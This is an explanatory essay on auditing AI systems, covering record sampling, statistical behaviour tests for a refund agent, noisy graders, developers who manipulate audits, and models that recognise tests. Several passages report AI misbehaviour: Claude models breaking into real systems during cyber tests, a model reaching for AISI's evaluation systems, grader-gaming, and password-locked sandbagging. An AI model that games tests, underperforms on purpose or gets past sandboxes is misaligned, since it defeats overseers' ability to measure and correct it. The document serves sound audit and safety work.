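Suppose the retailer's rules require a manipulation test before every release, meaning every change to the agent's instructions, tools or model. There were several hundred releases last year, too many for the auditor to read every file. If the retailer skipped the test for a share p of them, a file drawn at random has a 1 − p chance of being clean. The chance that n such files are all clean is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one skipped test is:

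1 − (1 − p)^n

If the retailer skipped 5% of the tests, 25 files give the auditor a 72% chance of finding one:

1 − 0.95^25 ≈ 0.72

If the retailer skipped 5% of its tests, the auditor needs 59 files for a 95% chance of finding a skipped one. If it skipped only 1%, 59 files would give the auditor a 45% chance, and reaching 95% would take 299. The scheme therefore has to set the rate of skipped tests it can tolerate before anyone can work out how many files are enough. An auditor who finds no skipped tests in 59 files can say with 95% confidence that the retailer skipped fewer than 5%, but can't say that it skipped none.

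The formula assumes a large number of releases. If there were only 40, and the retailer skipped the test for 2 of them, checking 25 files would give an 87% chance of finding at least one of the two, because each clean file the auditor rules out makes the remaining files more likely to be bad. With so few releases, the auditor might as well read all 40 files. The same applies to a frontier developer's major models, since Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major release roughly every 110 days, or about three a year. Sampling is more useful for the smaller changes between major releases.

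Two other assumptions are easier to overlook. The first is that the auditor draws each file separately. If the retailer skipped its tests only in the rush before Christmas, and the auditor reads every file from two randomly chosen weeks, the auditor may read 59 files but have only two chances to pick a week with skipped tests. The second is that the auditor recognises a skipped test in the file. If half the files with skipped tests contain a convincing false sign-off, only 2.5% of all files reveal a skipped test, and the chance of catching one in a sample of 59 falls from 95% to 78%.

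The calculation is invalid if the developer picks the files. With 400 releases and 20 skipped tests, the retailer has 380 clean files and could hand over 59 or even 300 of them without revealing a skipped test. This can happen without dishonesty, if a manager picks "good examples" to be helpful. The auditor should get the full list of releases, draw the sample with random numbers, and collect the files quickly, because a retailer that learns on Monday which files the auditor wants on Friday has four days to fill in missing forms.

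### Records that mislead

A random sample can't include a release that was never on the list. To check that the list is complete, the auditor needs a source that the people who compiled the list don't control. For instance, the retailer's servers log every version of the agent that went live, and the auditor can compare that log with the list.

The same problem arises with incidents. An auditor who starts from an incident report and looks for the event behind it can catch invented or embellished reports, but to catch omissions, the auditor has to start from the events. Complaints to the retailer's bank about missing refunds are a good place to begin, because customers make them whether or not staff open an incident file. If ten customers complained and only six of their cases appear in the incident log, the auditor has found four omissions.

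A developer can leave records out without meaning to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases where Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that the tests were simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have been online, and disclosed three incidents in July. To save time, it had relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in the missing set.

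The fourth incident was not among those 141,000 transcripts, so an auditor could not have found it by sampling them. Preparing records for an outsider exposed the gap. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The company found no other case as serious. Searching for telltale signs was the right method, because random sampling would almost certainly miss events this rare. But a Claude model was reviewing the conduct of other Claude models, and an outside auditor would want to know how often it misses an incident.

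Other records mislead because someone wrote them for the auditor. If the retailer's files contain thirty tidy incident reports, all created in the week before the audit, they are mainly evidence that staff were preparing for the audit. Such records are now easy to produce, because a language model can draft six months of plausible meeting notes in minutes. Records that arise as a by-product of work, such as payment logs and commit histories, are harder to fake convincingly because they carry dates, other people rely on them, and they have to agree with one another.

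A policy can also be genuine and well written but ignored. The retailer's handover procedure might require a member of staff to take over a conversation within ten minutes, at any hour. If the staff rota has nobody on duty after midnight, the auditor knows that there are hours every night when the procedure can't be followed. Audits of management systems, including those under ISO/IEC 42001, depend heavily on comparing policies with records in this way.

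### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An auditor can fairly easily look up whether someone ran a test before a release. Anthropic's August 2026 case that the risk from misalignment is low is much harder to check against records. It runs to over 60 pages, but its claims are numbered, so a reader can dispute them one by one.

One of these claims is that a model is very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone undetected. Anthropic gives four reasons: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to go wrong, the way it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. It rates such misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each reason alone, but "very unlikely" based on all four.

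Several pieces of modest evidence can add up to a strong case if they don't share a weakness. If one piece cuts the odds of misalignment to a fifth of their previous value, and an unrelated piece does the same, together they cut the odds to a twenty-fifth. But if both pieces depend on the model not recognising when it is in a test, neither is reliable when it does, so the second may add almost nothing to the first. Anthropic lists among the section's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

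Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the section for METR in October and call their review "relatively lightweight". They had only the internal version of the report, so they could follow the argument but had no logs to check the summaries against.

METR had seen more in earlier reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided existing internal materials, written answers and interviews with staff. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this October review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. For its March 2026 review of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read five passages withheld from the public and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

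The reviewers tentatively agreed with Anthropic about the risk, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. Their agreement is fragile because models' abilities change faster than any other part of the case. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger.

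They judged the report inadequate and also doubted that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk if there were one. If Anthropic's methods would have produced a reassuring report about a dangerous model too, the report is little evidence that the model is safe.

The withheld material lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring, so anyone who read only the published report would have formed too favourable a view. Something similar happened with the report's section on automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it called exceeding two "plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

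In both cases the public version was more reassuring. Two cases aren't enough to establish a pattern, and there can be good security reasons for withholding details. Still, an auditor who obtains both versions of a document should compare them line by line, since the differences may be informative. Even full access may not settle a question. In its later assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to put it together.

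In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who has worked on METR's investigations, argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove, so she thinks it is premature to talk of auditing them. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge the investigators as well as the companies.

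Her objection is strong against a claim like "the risk is low", but weaker against the narrower claims that support it. If a developer claimed that staff looked into every internal monitoring alert within a day, an auditor could check the times for 59 alerts drawn at random. A conclusion about catastrophe would need a great many such claims, and an argument that together they were enough.

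## What does testing a system's behaviour establish?

The retailer's records might prove that a supervisor rechecked refunds every month. To find out how often the refund agent pays out wrongly, someone has to judge how it handles a set of cases, either real refunds from its logs or new conversations that the auditor sets up.

### From a population of cases to a result

Nobody wrote down the rules that a trained model follows, so an auditor can't check them by reading. In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) point out that a model may handle three or four inputs correctly and fail on another that lies among them. In their view, the only way to learn how often a model fails is to test it on a random sample of inputs and count the failures.

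Before sampling, the auditor has to define the population, meaning all the uses the result should cover. For the refund agent, this might be every refund conversation in the British shop over a year, in their actual proportions. Nessler and colleagues want a description clear enough for an informed outsider to draw cases from it. If the description leaves out December, the result doesn't cover the Christmas rush.

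Once the developer has finished the system, the auditor draws test cases that the developer hasn't seen. Nessler and colleagues treat any leak as cheating, even if the information is only in an engineer's head. They also reject fixed test sets for certification, because once a certificate has commercial value, the cases will end up in the training data. The retailer didn't train its model, but it could similarly tailor its system to the test by adding an instruction for each case it knew about.

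An auditor can't test a conversational agent simply by replaying an old conversation, because the customer's second message responded to what the agent said then, and the agent may now say something different. A person or another language model has to play the customer, and may be more patient or articulate than real customers.

The auditor also fixes the pass mark, the number of cases and the definition of a failure before running any tests. Someone who has seen the results can easily choose a pass mark that the agent happens to meet. According to Nessler and colleagues, the pass mark should come from an analysis of the risks, so a retailer that could lose £5,000 on one refund needs a stricter pass mark than one that sells cheap items such as socks.

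During the test, the agent needs the same instructions, tools and settings that customers get. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its replies vary. Testers do this to get steadier results, but it can also change the average score.

The last steps are to grade the cases and report the result with its uncertainty. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that needs at least 90% accuracy and scores 94% on a test. If the test had 100 cases, a system with exactly 90% accuracy would have an 11.7% chance of scoring at least 94%, so luck is a reasonable explanation. With 200 cases, the chance falls to 3.2%, so under the usual 5% cut-off the system passes only the 200-case test.

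Some test results are inconclusive. Suppose the auditor finds 5 improper refunds in 3,000, or 0.17%, when the limit is 0.1%. An agent exactly at the limit would produce 5 or more about 18% of the time, so the auditor hasn't proved that the agent exceeds the limit. The auditor also hasn't shown that the agent meets it, so a certifier has to refuse the certificate.

### What a run without failures rules out

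If the agent fails in a share p of cases, the chance that n independent cases are all clean is (1 − p)^n, just as it was for the files with skipped tests. To rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence, the auditor needs enough cases to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln(1 − p) is negative, gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Failures in a million cases at that rate |
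|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |

Because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, the answer for small rates is about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three.

A retailer could truthfully advertise that its agent handled 299 refund conversations without a mistake, but the agent could still have a failure rate of up to 1%, or 10,000 improper refunds in a million such conversations. The scheme's limit is 1 failure in 1,000 conversations, so the auditor needs 2,995 conversations without a mistake.

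An auditor needs many more test cases if the system fails even once. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that ruling out a 5% failure rate with 90% confidence takes 45 cases with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. For the refund agent's limit, at 95% confidence, the auditor would need about 4,700 cases with one failure and 6,300 with two. The auditor has to set the number of cases and allowed failures in advance, because adding cases until the result is acceptable gives an agent that fails too often extra chances to pass.

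A test that allows no failures also often rejects good agents. If the retailer is right that only 0.04% of refunds break policy, its agent has just a 30% chance of passing all 2,995 cases. A test of 12,000 cases that allows up to six failures would pass the same agent about 80% of the time and still reject an agent whose violation rate is at the limit 95% of the time. Whoever designs the scheme has to decide whether the fairer test justifies running four times as many cases.

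Sampling is impractical for very rare failures. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that it would take about three billion runs without a failure to show that a program fails no more than once in a billion. It proposes proving that the program works on most inputs and sampling only the rest. The retailer can do something similar by having ordinary payment software block every refund above £200. An auditor can then check a short piece of code instead of testing for a mistaken £5,000 refund that might occur once in ten million conversations.

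Conclusions from a test should apply only to the population sampled. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) is a good example. After a translation program succeeded in all 604 cases, the paper concludes only that the program's failure rate is below about 0.5% for cases drawn from the same mixture of prompts and models.

### Related cases

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, and test writers often break this assumption to save time. Suppose the auditor writes 300 templates, such as "my parcel arrived damaged", and makes 10 variants of each by changing the product and the customer's name. An agent that mishandles one damaged kettle will probably mishandle the damaged toaster too. If the correlation between results from the same template is 0.5, the 3,000 cases carry about as much information as:

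3,000 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 545

independent ones. If all of them are clean, the auditor can rule out a failure rate of about 0.55%, which is more than five times the limit.

The auditor can't estimate the correlation from a clean run, because there are no failures to show whether they cluster. The scheme must either assume a value or, more cautiously, count each template once. With 300 templates, a clean run would then rule out only failure rates above about 1%. Writing more templates with fewer variants of each takes longer but is usually a better use of the auditor's time.

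Miller, who works at Anthropic, found large effects of this kind in published tests. One reading test has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in the average score, about three times as large. The test was therefore about as informative as one with a little over 1,000 unrelated questions. On another reading test the standard error grew by only 10%, so an auditor can't work out how much to discount from the number of questions per passage alone.

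Running the same case repeatedly also has limited value, because it shows only whether the agent handles that case consistently, not how it handles cases missing from the test suite.

### Ordinary use and deliberate attack

A random sample of customers contains few fraudsters and perhaps no skilled ones. The second requirement, resistance to manipulation, therefore needs an adversarial test, in which the auditor searches for the worst thing a user can make the agent do. Nessler and colleagues explain that a good score on random prompts doesn't predict the result of this test, because a hostile user can search for a failure by rewording the request and trying again.

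Random sampling and attack testing support different claims in the audit report. If a random sample of 2,995 refunds contains no policy violations, the auditor can write that, with 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 1,000 refunds break policy in ordinary use. If an attack succeeds, the auditor can write that a customer who poses as a courier can obtain a refund. If it fails, the auditor can write only something like "two experienced testers spent 40 hours, with full knowledge of the filters, and found no way to obtain an improper refund".

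An auditor shouldn't convert attack results into a failure rate. If 3 of 500 attempts succeed, that doesn't mean the system will fail 0.6% of the time with customers, because the testers' attempts aren't a sample of what customers will do. One of the three successful prompts might work every time, and anyone who finds it on a forum can use it.

A claim about resistance also has to name the attacks it covers. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, say that a robustness claim should identify the system, the conditions and the criterion for acceptable behaviour, because evidence about one kind of change doesn't carry over to others. An agent that detects lies about missing parcels may still obey an instruction that a customer has hidden in the delivery notes. Testing the model alone isn't enough, because failures can come from the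 way the system's components interact.

Schweighofer and colleagues ask developers to assess the possible routes of attack and the available defences, and then to test the system with the best current attack methods. They also want to know how much any installed defence adds. It matters that the attack methods are current. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, meaning wordings that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. A clean result that human testers obtained the month before would be weaker evidence after that.

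### When the grader is wrong

Someone has to decide whether each of the 3,000 refunds was proper. Auditors increasingly give this job to a language model, which is fast and cheap but makes mistakes in both directions. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes out how these mistakes shift the result:

observed rate = catch rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

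Suppose 0.1% of an agent's refunds are improper, which is exactly the allowed limit, and the grader catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of proper refunds. The grader then flags 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999, or about 1.1%, of all refunds. The agent's measured rate is about eleven times the limit, even though nearly all of the flagged refunds are proper.

Anyone who knows the grader's two error rates can reverse the calculation, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

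true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

When failures are rare, this correction is sensitive to small errors in the grader's estimated error rates. If the auditor estimates the false-alarm rate at 1.2% instead of 1%, the corrected rate of improper refunds is about −0.1%, which is impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports this problem with real data. Three of four corrected rates for a film catalogue were negative because one of the grader's error rates was estimated from only three human labels.

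With the refund agent, it is simpler to have people recheck every refund the grader flags, about 33 in 3,000, of which about 3 would actually be improper. Rechecking removes the false alarms but not the misses. To measure the misses, the auditor can plant improper refunds among the cases and count how many the grader catches. If it catches 90%, a clean run of 2,995 rules out a rate of about 0.11% instead of 0.1%. If it catches half, the run rules out only a rate of 0.2%.

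A grader can miss far more than half of the defects. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a live agent, similar to the refund agent, that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automated check failed none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Auditors cannot correct a result like this, because a check that never flags anything gives the same result however many defects there are.

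Part of the cause was that the developers had connected the final verdict only to crashes and a few fixed rules. The language model acting as grader noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but none of its notes could fail a conversation. The grader also had only three headings to score under, so it filed 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under "brand voice". It had no heading for safety problems, such as when a test customer mentioned a dairy allergy after ordering and asked the agent to confirm the order anyway. An auditor who plants a known failure should therefore check whether it affects the final verdict.

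Human reviewers need checking as well. In another batch, Zhang and colleagues' reviewers raised 147 suspected problems, and a second round of review, meant to refute them, confirmed 85. Reviewers should also judge each case before they see the machine's verdict, which might otherwise sway them.

### The TÜV Austria catalogue

TÜV Austria, an inspection and certification company, has built an audit catalogue around this kind of statistical test. It began the work in 2019 with the machine-learning institute at Johannes Kepler University Linz, and they published the approach in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The version Schweighofer and colleagues describe covers secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. The 13 sections on functional requirements follow a system from the definition of its purpose to its use and documentation.

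Behavioural testing centres on three elements that Nessler and colleagues proposed: a statistically defined domain of use, minimum performance requirements, and a test on independently drawn cases. The domain definition must describe the intended use, the technical requirements for inputs, and how to draw samples.

Schweighofer and colleagues show why the recipe matters with the example of a system that checks metal parts for scratches. Of the parts, 80% are blue and 20% are red. If the auditor draws parts at random, a system can score 80% by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If the auditor draws equal numbers of each colour, a system that scores 80% must be right on at least 60% of the red parts. A reader who sees only "80% accurate" can't tell which test the auditor used. Similarly, if business customers account for 2% of refunds, the refund agent could handle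 all of their refunds wrongly and still do well overall, so the scheme might set a separate error limit for them.

The company's auditors have met many faults in practice:

- Developers trained and tested a system on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland but planned to use it across Europe.
- Instead of photographing parts in certain operating conditions, they imitated those conditions with image filters.
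- Test sets were too small to support a confident conclusion, or the developers skipped the statistical test altogether.
- Developers looked hard at cases that met their expectations and paid little attention to poor results, or ignored a systematic weakness because the overall score seemed good enough.
- They never considered that users might try to manipulate the system.

Another common fault is data leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the system during development. Some developers had put frames from the same video in both the training and the test data. In a well-known study, the developers of a model that detects pneumonia split 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients at random, so some patients appeared in both sets and the model could recognise patients instead of the disease. Performance fell when they later kept each patient's X-rays in one set. Researchers have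 found leakage in 648 published papers across 30 fields, according to *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026).

Schweighofer and colleagues also warn about running many tests and suggest a stricter cut-off for each one. If five independent tests each have a 5% chance of wrongly passing a system, the chance of at least one wrong pass is 23%. This risk matters less when a certificate requires a pass on every test, because a system that breaks one requirement must still wrongly pass the test for that requirement. Retakes are more dangerous because a system exactly at the limit has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten fresh tests, so a scheme should cap the number of retakes or make each one harder.

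The catalogue suits systems with a clear right answer, such as a scratch detector, better than it suits conversational agents. Even for the simpler systems, people can interpret the domain definition differently, and the catalogue relies on how an "average informed user" would understand it. The list of faults comes from the firm that sells the audits and has no counts, so it is useful as a warning but doesn't show how common each fault is. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) adds that the full catalogue isn't public. A customer who sees the certificate therefore can't look up every requirement the system had to meet.

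### Whether the test measures what the requirement says

A test can measure the wrong thing even when the auditor draws the cases perfectly and grades them without error. Suppose the auditor tests the handover requirement with 3,000 messages that include the words "speak to a person", and the agent passes every one on to staff. This shows that the agent recognises the phrase, but not that it would hand over a real customer who writes "this is useless, is anyone there?"

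Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on tests of language models and warned that when validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks: different tests of the same ability should give similar results, and tests of different abilities should be distinguishable. The auditor could compare the agent's score on the scripted handover test with its score on a sample of real conversations in which staff agree that a handover was needed. If the agent scores 99% on the scripted test and 60% on the real conversations, the scripted test is a poor measure of how well it handles real handovers.

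Sometimes the requirement is flawed. The refund agent can meet the first requirement by refusing every claim that is at all complicated, because the limit applies only to refunds it issues. The test would accurately measure what the scheme required, but honest customers would still lose their money. A carefully designed scheme would also limit wrongful refusals.

Small changes in a prompt can also change the result. In April 2026, AISI reported that the phrasing of users' messages affects how sycophantic models are. Krywko describes an experiment by the nonprofit lab Transluce in which models answered the same tasks differently depending on who they were told was asking, though the effects were small on average. If the auditor writes every test message in the same polite English, the result may not hold for customers who are curt, confused or writing in their second language.

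### How hard the auditor tried

When a test is used to support a claim that a system can't do something, the result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort put into drawing out what the system can do. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which AISI published in October 2025, notes that adapting an agent to a task can improve its performance, and that a pass rate alone doesn't show how much better the agent could do. A model that fails at a cyberattack with a bare command line might succeed with better tools.

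Test results also depend on how much computing power an agent can use. Most tests stop an agent after it has used a fixed number of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, reports what changed when researchers raised that limit. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software-engineering tasks by about 25%. About 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks were solved only when an agent had at least 10 million tokens. No model finished a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million.

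The token limit also affects how dangerous the best models appear. AISI estimates the length of cyber task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the leading models, this rose from about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. If an auditor had used the lower limit and reported that a model couldn't handle a full day's work, that finding would have reflected the token limit more than the model's ability.

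More computing power doesn't always improve a model's score. On a test of health questions, every model AISI tried stopped improving within its usual budget. METR (2026) suggests that a raw score is good enough when extra spending makes little difference, but that the measure has to account for spending when it makes a large difference. The auditor should therefore run the test at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest one, the auditor can report only that the model is at least this capable.

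Auditors also need to examine successful runs, because AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. They can read the transcripts to see whether the agent solved the problem or found a way round it.

The right budget depends on the claim. To estimate how often the refund agent errs in ordinary use, the auditor should give it the same budget it has in the shop, since a larger budget might make the agent look more careful than it is. To support a claim that a frontier model can't carry out a serious cyberattack, the auditor should spend at least as much as a determined attacker could. The same money buys more tokens as prices fall, so a finding that a model can't do something may stop being true even if nobody changes the model.

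## Can test results be trusted when the developer or the model knows it is being tested?

The auditor can draw a conclusion about ordinary use from 2,995 error-free test refunds only if the refund agent treats test cases and real customers alike. The retailer might prepare the agent specially for the audit, or change it afterwards. Even if the retailer does neither, the model might respond differently because something about the conversation looks like a test.

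### Developers who know the questions

Regulators can look for scams by searching Meta's public library of the adverts on its platforms. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators were searching for, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the scam adverts it found. This made the problem look smaller to the regulators and spared Meta the cost of checking advertisers systematically.

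Most of the theory about such manipulation concerns fairness audits, which often measure the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. If a lender approves 70% of men and 60% of women, the gap is 10 percentage points.

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, describe how a company could exploit its knowledge of the auditor's questions after an audit. In a simplified version of their example, a lender approves everyone, and 2,000 women might apply. The auditor submits 1,000 of their applications, sees them all approved, and correctly concludes that there is no gap between the approval rates for men and women. The lender then switches to a model that still approves those 1,000 women and all the men, but rejects the other 1,000 women. The gap is now 50 percentage points, but an auditor who resubmits the same 1,000 applications will still see them all approved.

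Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays accurate for every model the company could switch to without contradicting answers it has already given. This is feasible for simple models. For example, if the auditor knows that a lender approves everyone above some fixed income, the auditor can work out how the lender treats everyone else by asking a few questions near the cut-off.

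*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that carefully chosen questions protect an audit no better than a random sample when the model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, because one answer then reveals nothing about the next. Suppose the auditor has checked the model's answers for 10% of each group. The gap between the groups can in principle lie anywhere from −1 to +1, a range of 2, and the audit only reduces the range open to the company to 1.8. In experiments with four kinds of model, the room for manipulation grew with the model's capacity, meaning the variety of patterns it can fit. Large language models have very high capacity, and nobody can list every conversation a refund agent might have, let alone test 10% of them.

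Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much a determined company could still widen the gap after the best possible audit of a given size:

increase in the gap ≥ (N − B) / s

N is the number of people whose decisions the company would have to reverse to make the gap as wide as possible, B is the number of cases the auditor can check, and s is the size of the larger group. With two groups of 1,000 and half of each approved, N is 1,000. If the auditor checks 200 cases, the company can still widen the gap from zero to 80 percentage points. The real models in the experiments allowed less manipulation because they couldn't fit every pattern. Larger audits reduced the manipulation further but didn't eliminate it.

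These are worst cases, in which the company is willing to reverse any decision the auditor hasn't seen. They also involve changes made after the audit, so they matter much less if the auditor can prove that the model in use is still the one it tested. A random sample remains a good way to measure that model.

### Altered answers and how to catch them

A developer can also alter answers during the audit, and it may need to alter only a few. In an audit with 200 questions about each of two groups, changing two answers is enough to hide one percentage point of the gap between the groups.

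To catch this, an auditor can include check questions to which it already knows the system's real answer, perhaps because it asked them earlier as an ordinary customer. The 2026 paper by Godinot and colleagues gives the chance that at least one check question exposes the tampering:

1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

Here the developer has altered m of n answers, the auditor has k check questions, and q is the chance that the developer can't tell a check question from the rest. If 2 of 400 answers are altered and q is 0.8, five check questions expose the developer 2% of the time, and 50 expose it 18% of the time. Larger deceptions are easier to catch. Hiding 10 points requires altering 20 answers, which 50 check questions would expose 87% of the time.

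Godinot and colleagues also propose hiding the audit questions in a larger set. The developer might answer 2,000 questions and commit to the answers cryptographically, so that it can't change them later. The auditor then collects 400 of the answers through private information retrieval, which keeps the developer from learning which ones were collected. To be fairly sure of passing on any 400, the developer has to alter more answers than it otherwise would, which makes the manipulation easier to detect. In the experiments, this often roughly doubled the estimated chance of detection, although the chance stayed very small when one group made up only 8% of the data. The estimates assume that the developer wants to be fairly sure of passing, and a developer willing to risk failing could alter fewer answers.

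Auditors can also keep some of their data secret from the developer. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the developer knows what the auditor will compare its answers with, it can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. A private set of cases with known correct outcomes works better, because heavily altered answers will disagree with those outcomes too often. But in the paper's experiments, which used up to 5,000 cases, the amount of unfairness a developer could hide fell to zero in only one of four set-ups, an easy task on which honest models made few mistakes. On harder tasks, honest models also get many cases wrong, so the auditor has to tolerate some disagreement, which lets a dishonest developer hide some unfairness.

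For the refund agent, a private set could consist of disputes that a bank or courier has already settled. The auditor could also send mystery shoppers, who buy real goods through ordinary accounts and ask for refunds. The retailer can't easily prepare for them, and the agent sees a real order. But 59 purchases without a mistake rule out only failure rates of 5% or more, so mystery shopping is more useful as a check on the main test than as a replacement for it. It is also unsuitable for dangerous requests, such as asking a public chatbot for help with a pathogen, because a request that succeeded would do harm.

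### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured it in 12 models. The researchers collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model several questions about whether a transcript came from a test. A model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

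A model that recognises a test when asked may not notice it otherwise, so Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition. This limit assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. Recognition is also hard to measure reliably because the best question wording differs between models, and ratings of the real conversations depended partly on which company's model took part.

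Developers look for spontaneous recognition in two ways. One is to count how often a model writes that it may be in a test. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Li and colleagues, Anthropic saw this rise from 20% to 80% over the course of training. The other is to look for signs of recognition in the model's activations. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives results from both methods:

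| Signs of recognition | Share of the model's turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the text only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

Excluding unclear cases, the model's activations showed signs that it recognized the test in 7.6% of turns, but its text said so in only 1.1%. An auditor who read only the text would have missed about six in seven of these cases. About 29% of conversations had such signs in the activations.

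Later models show the same pattern. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the developer's report on the new model) that the model mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, and that tests could largely be distinguished from real use using its activations.

A model's recognition of a test matters to an auditor only if it changes what the model does. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic has so far found "only modest behavioral effects". According to a vendor blog's summary of the Claude Fable 5 system card (Digital Applied, 2026), the model showed hidden signs of recognising that it was being graded in about 24% of training episodes on coding exercises where gaming the grader was a high risk. This affected how the model presented its work but not the code. However, recognition can also affect safety-relevant behaviour. Li and colleagues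 cite several experiments in which researchers changed such behaviour by suppressing the activity associated with recognising a test.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. A model may take risks in a simulation that it wouldn't take if the consequences were real. It may also cheat to get a better score. A configuration error had made one cyber test impossible to solve, and a model taking it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. Test results can therefore be wrong in either direction, so an auditor can't correct them by assuming that the model behaves a bit worse in real use.

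### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, is a particular concern when the test is meant to show that a model can't do something dangerous. AISI found that models can sometimes sandbag when told to, but had no evidence that they do so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging. One team trained five models. Two sandbagged, hiding some of their ability unless the prompt contained a password, and three were honest but had odd habits, such as switching languages. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which was which by reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining activations. It identified one of the sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly accused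 all three honest ones.

The auditing team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This time it classified two of the five correctly, still worse than chance. Training on a single correct worked example was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models, which exposed the one the team had missed earlier. But training also improved some of the honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

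An auditor often doesn't need that proof. If the claim is that a model can't carry out a serious cyberattack, the auditor can train it on a few correct examples, test it again and report the higher score, whatever the reason for the improvement. Taylor and colleagues recommend this training as a short-term remedy. It requires permission to fine-tune the model, and it may work less well on models that sandbag on their own than on password-locked models. The game had only one auditing team and a handful of models, so it doesn't provide a detection rate that a certification scheme could use.

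### Searching for planted behaviours

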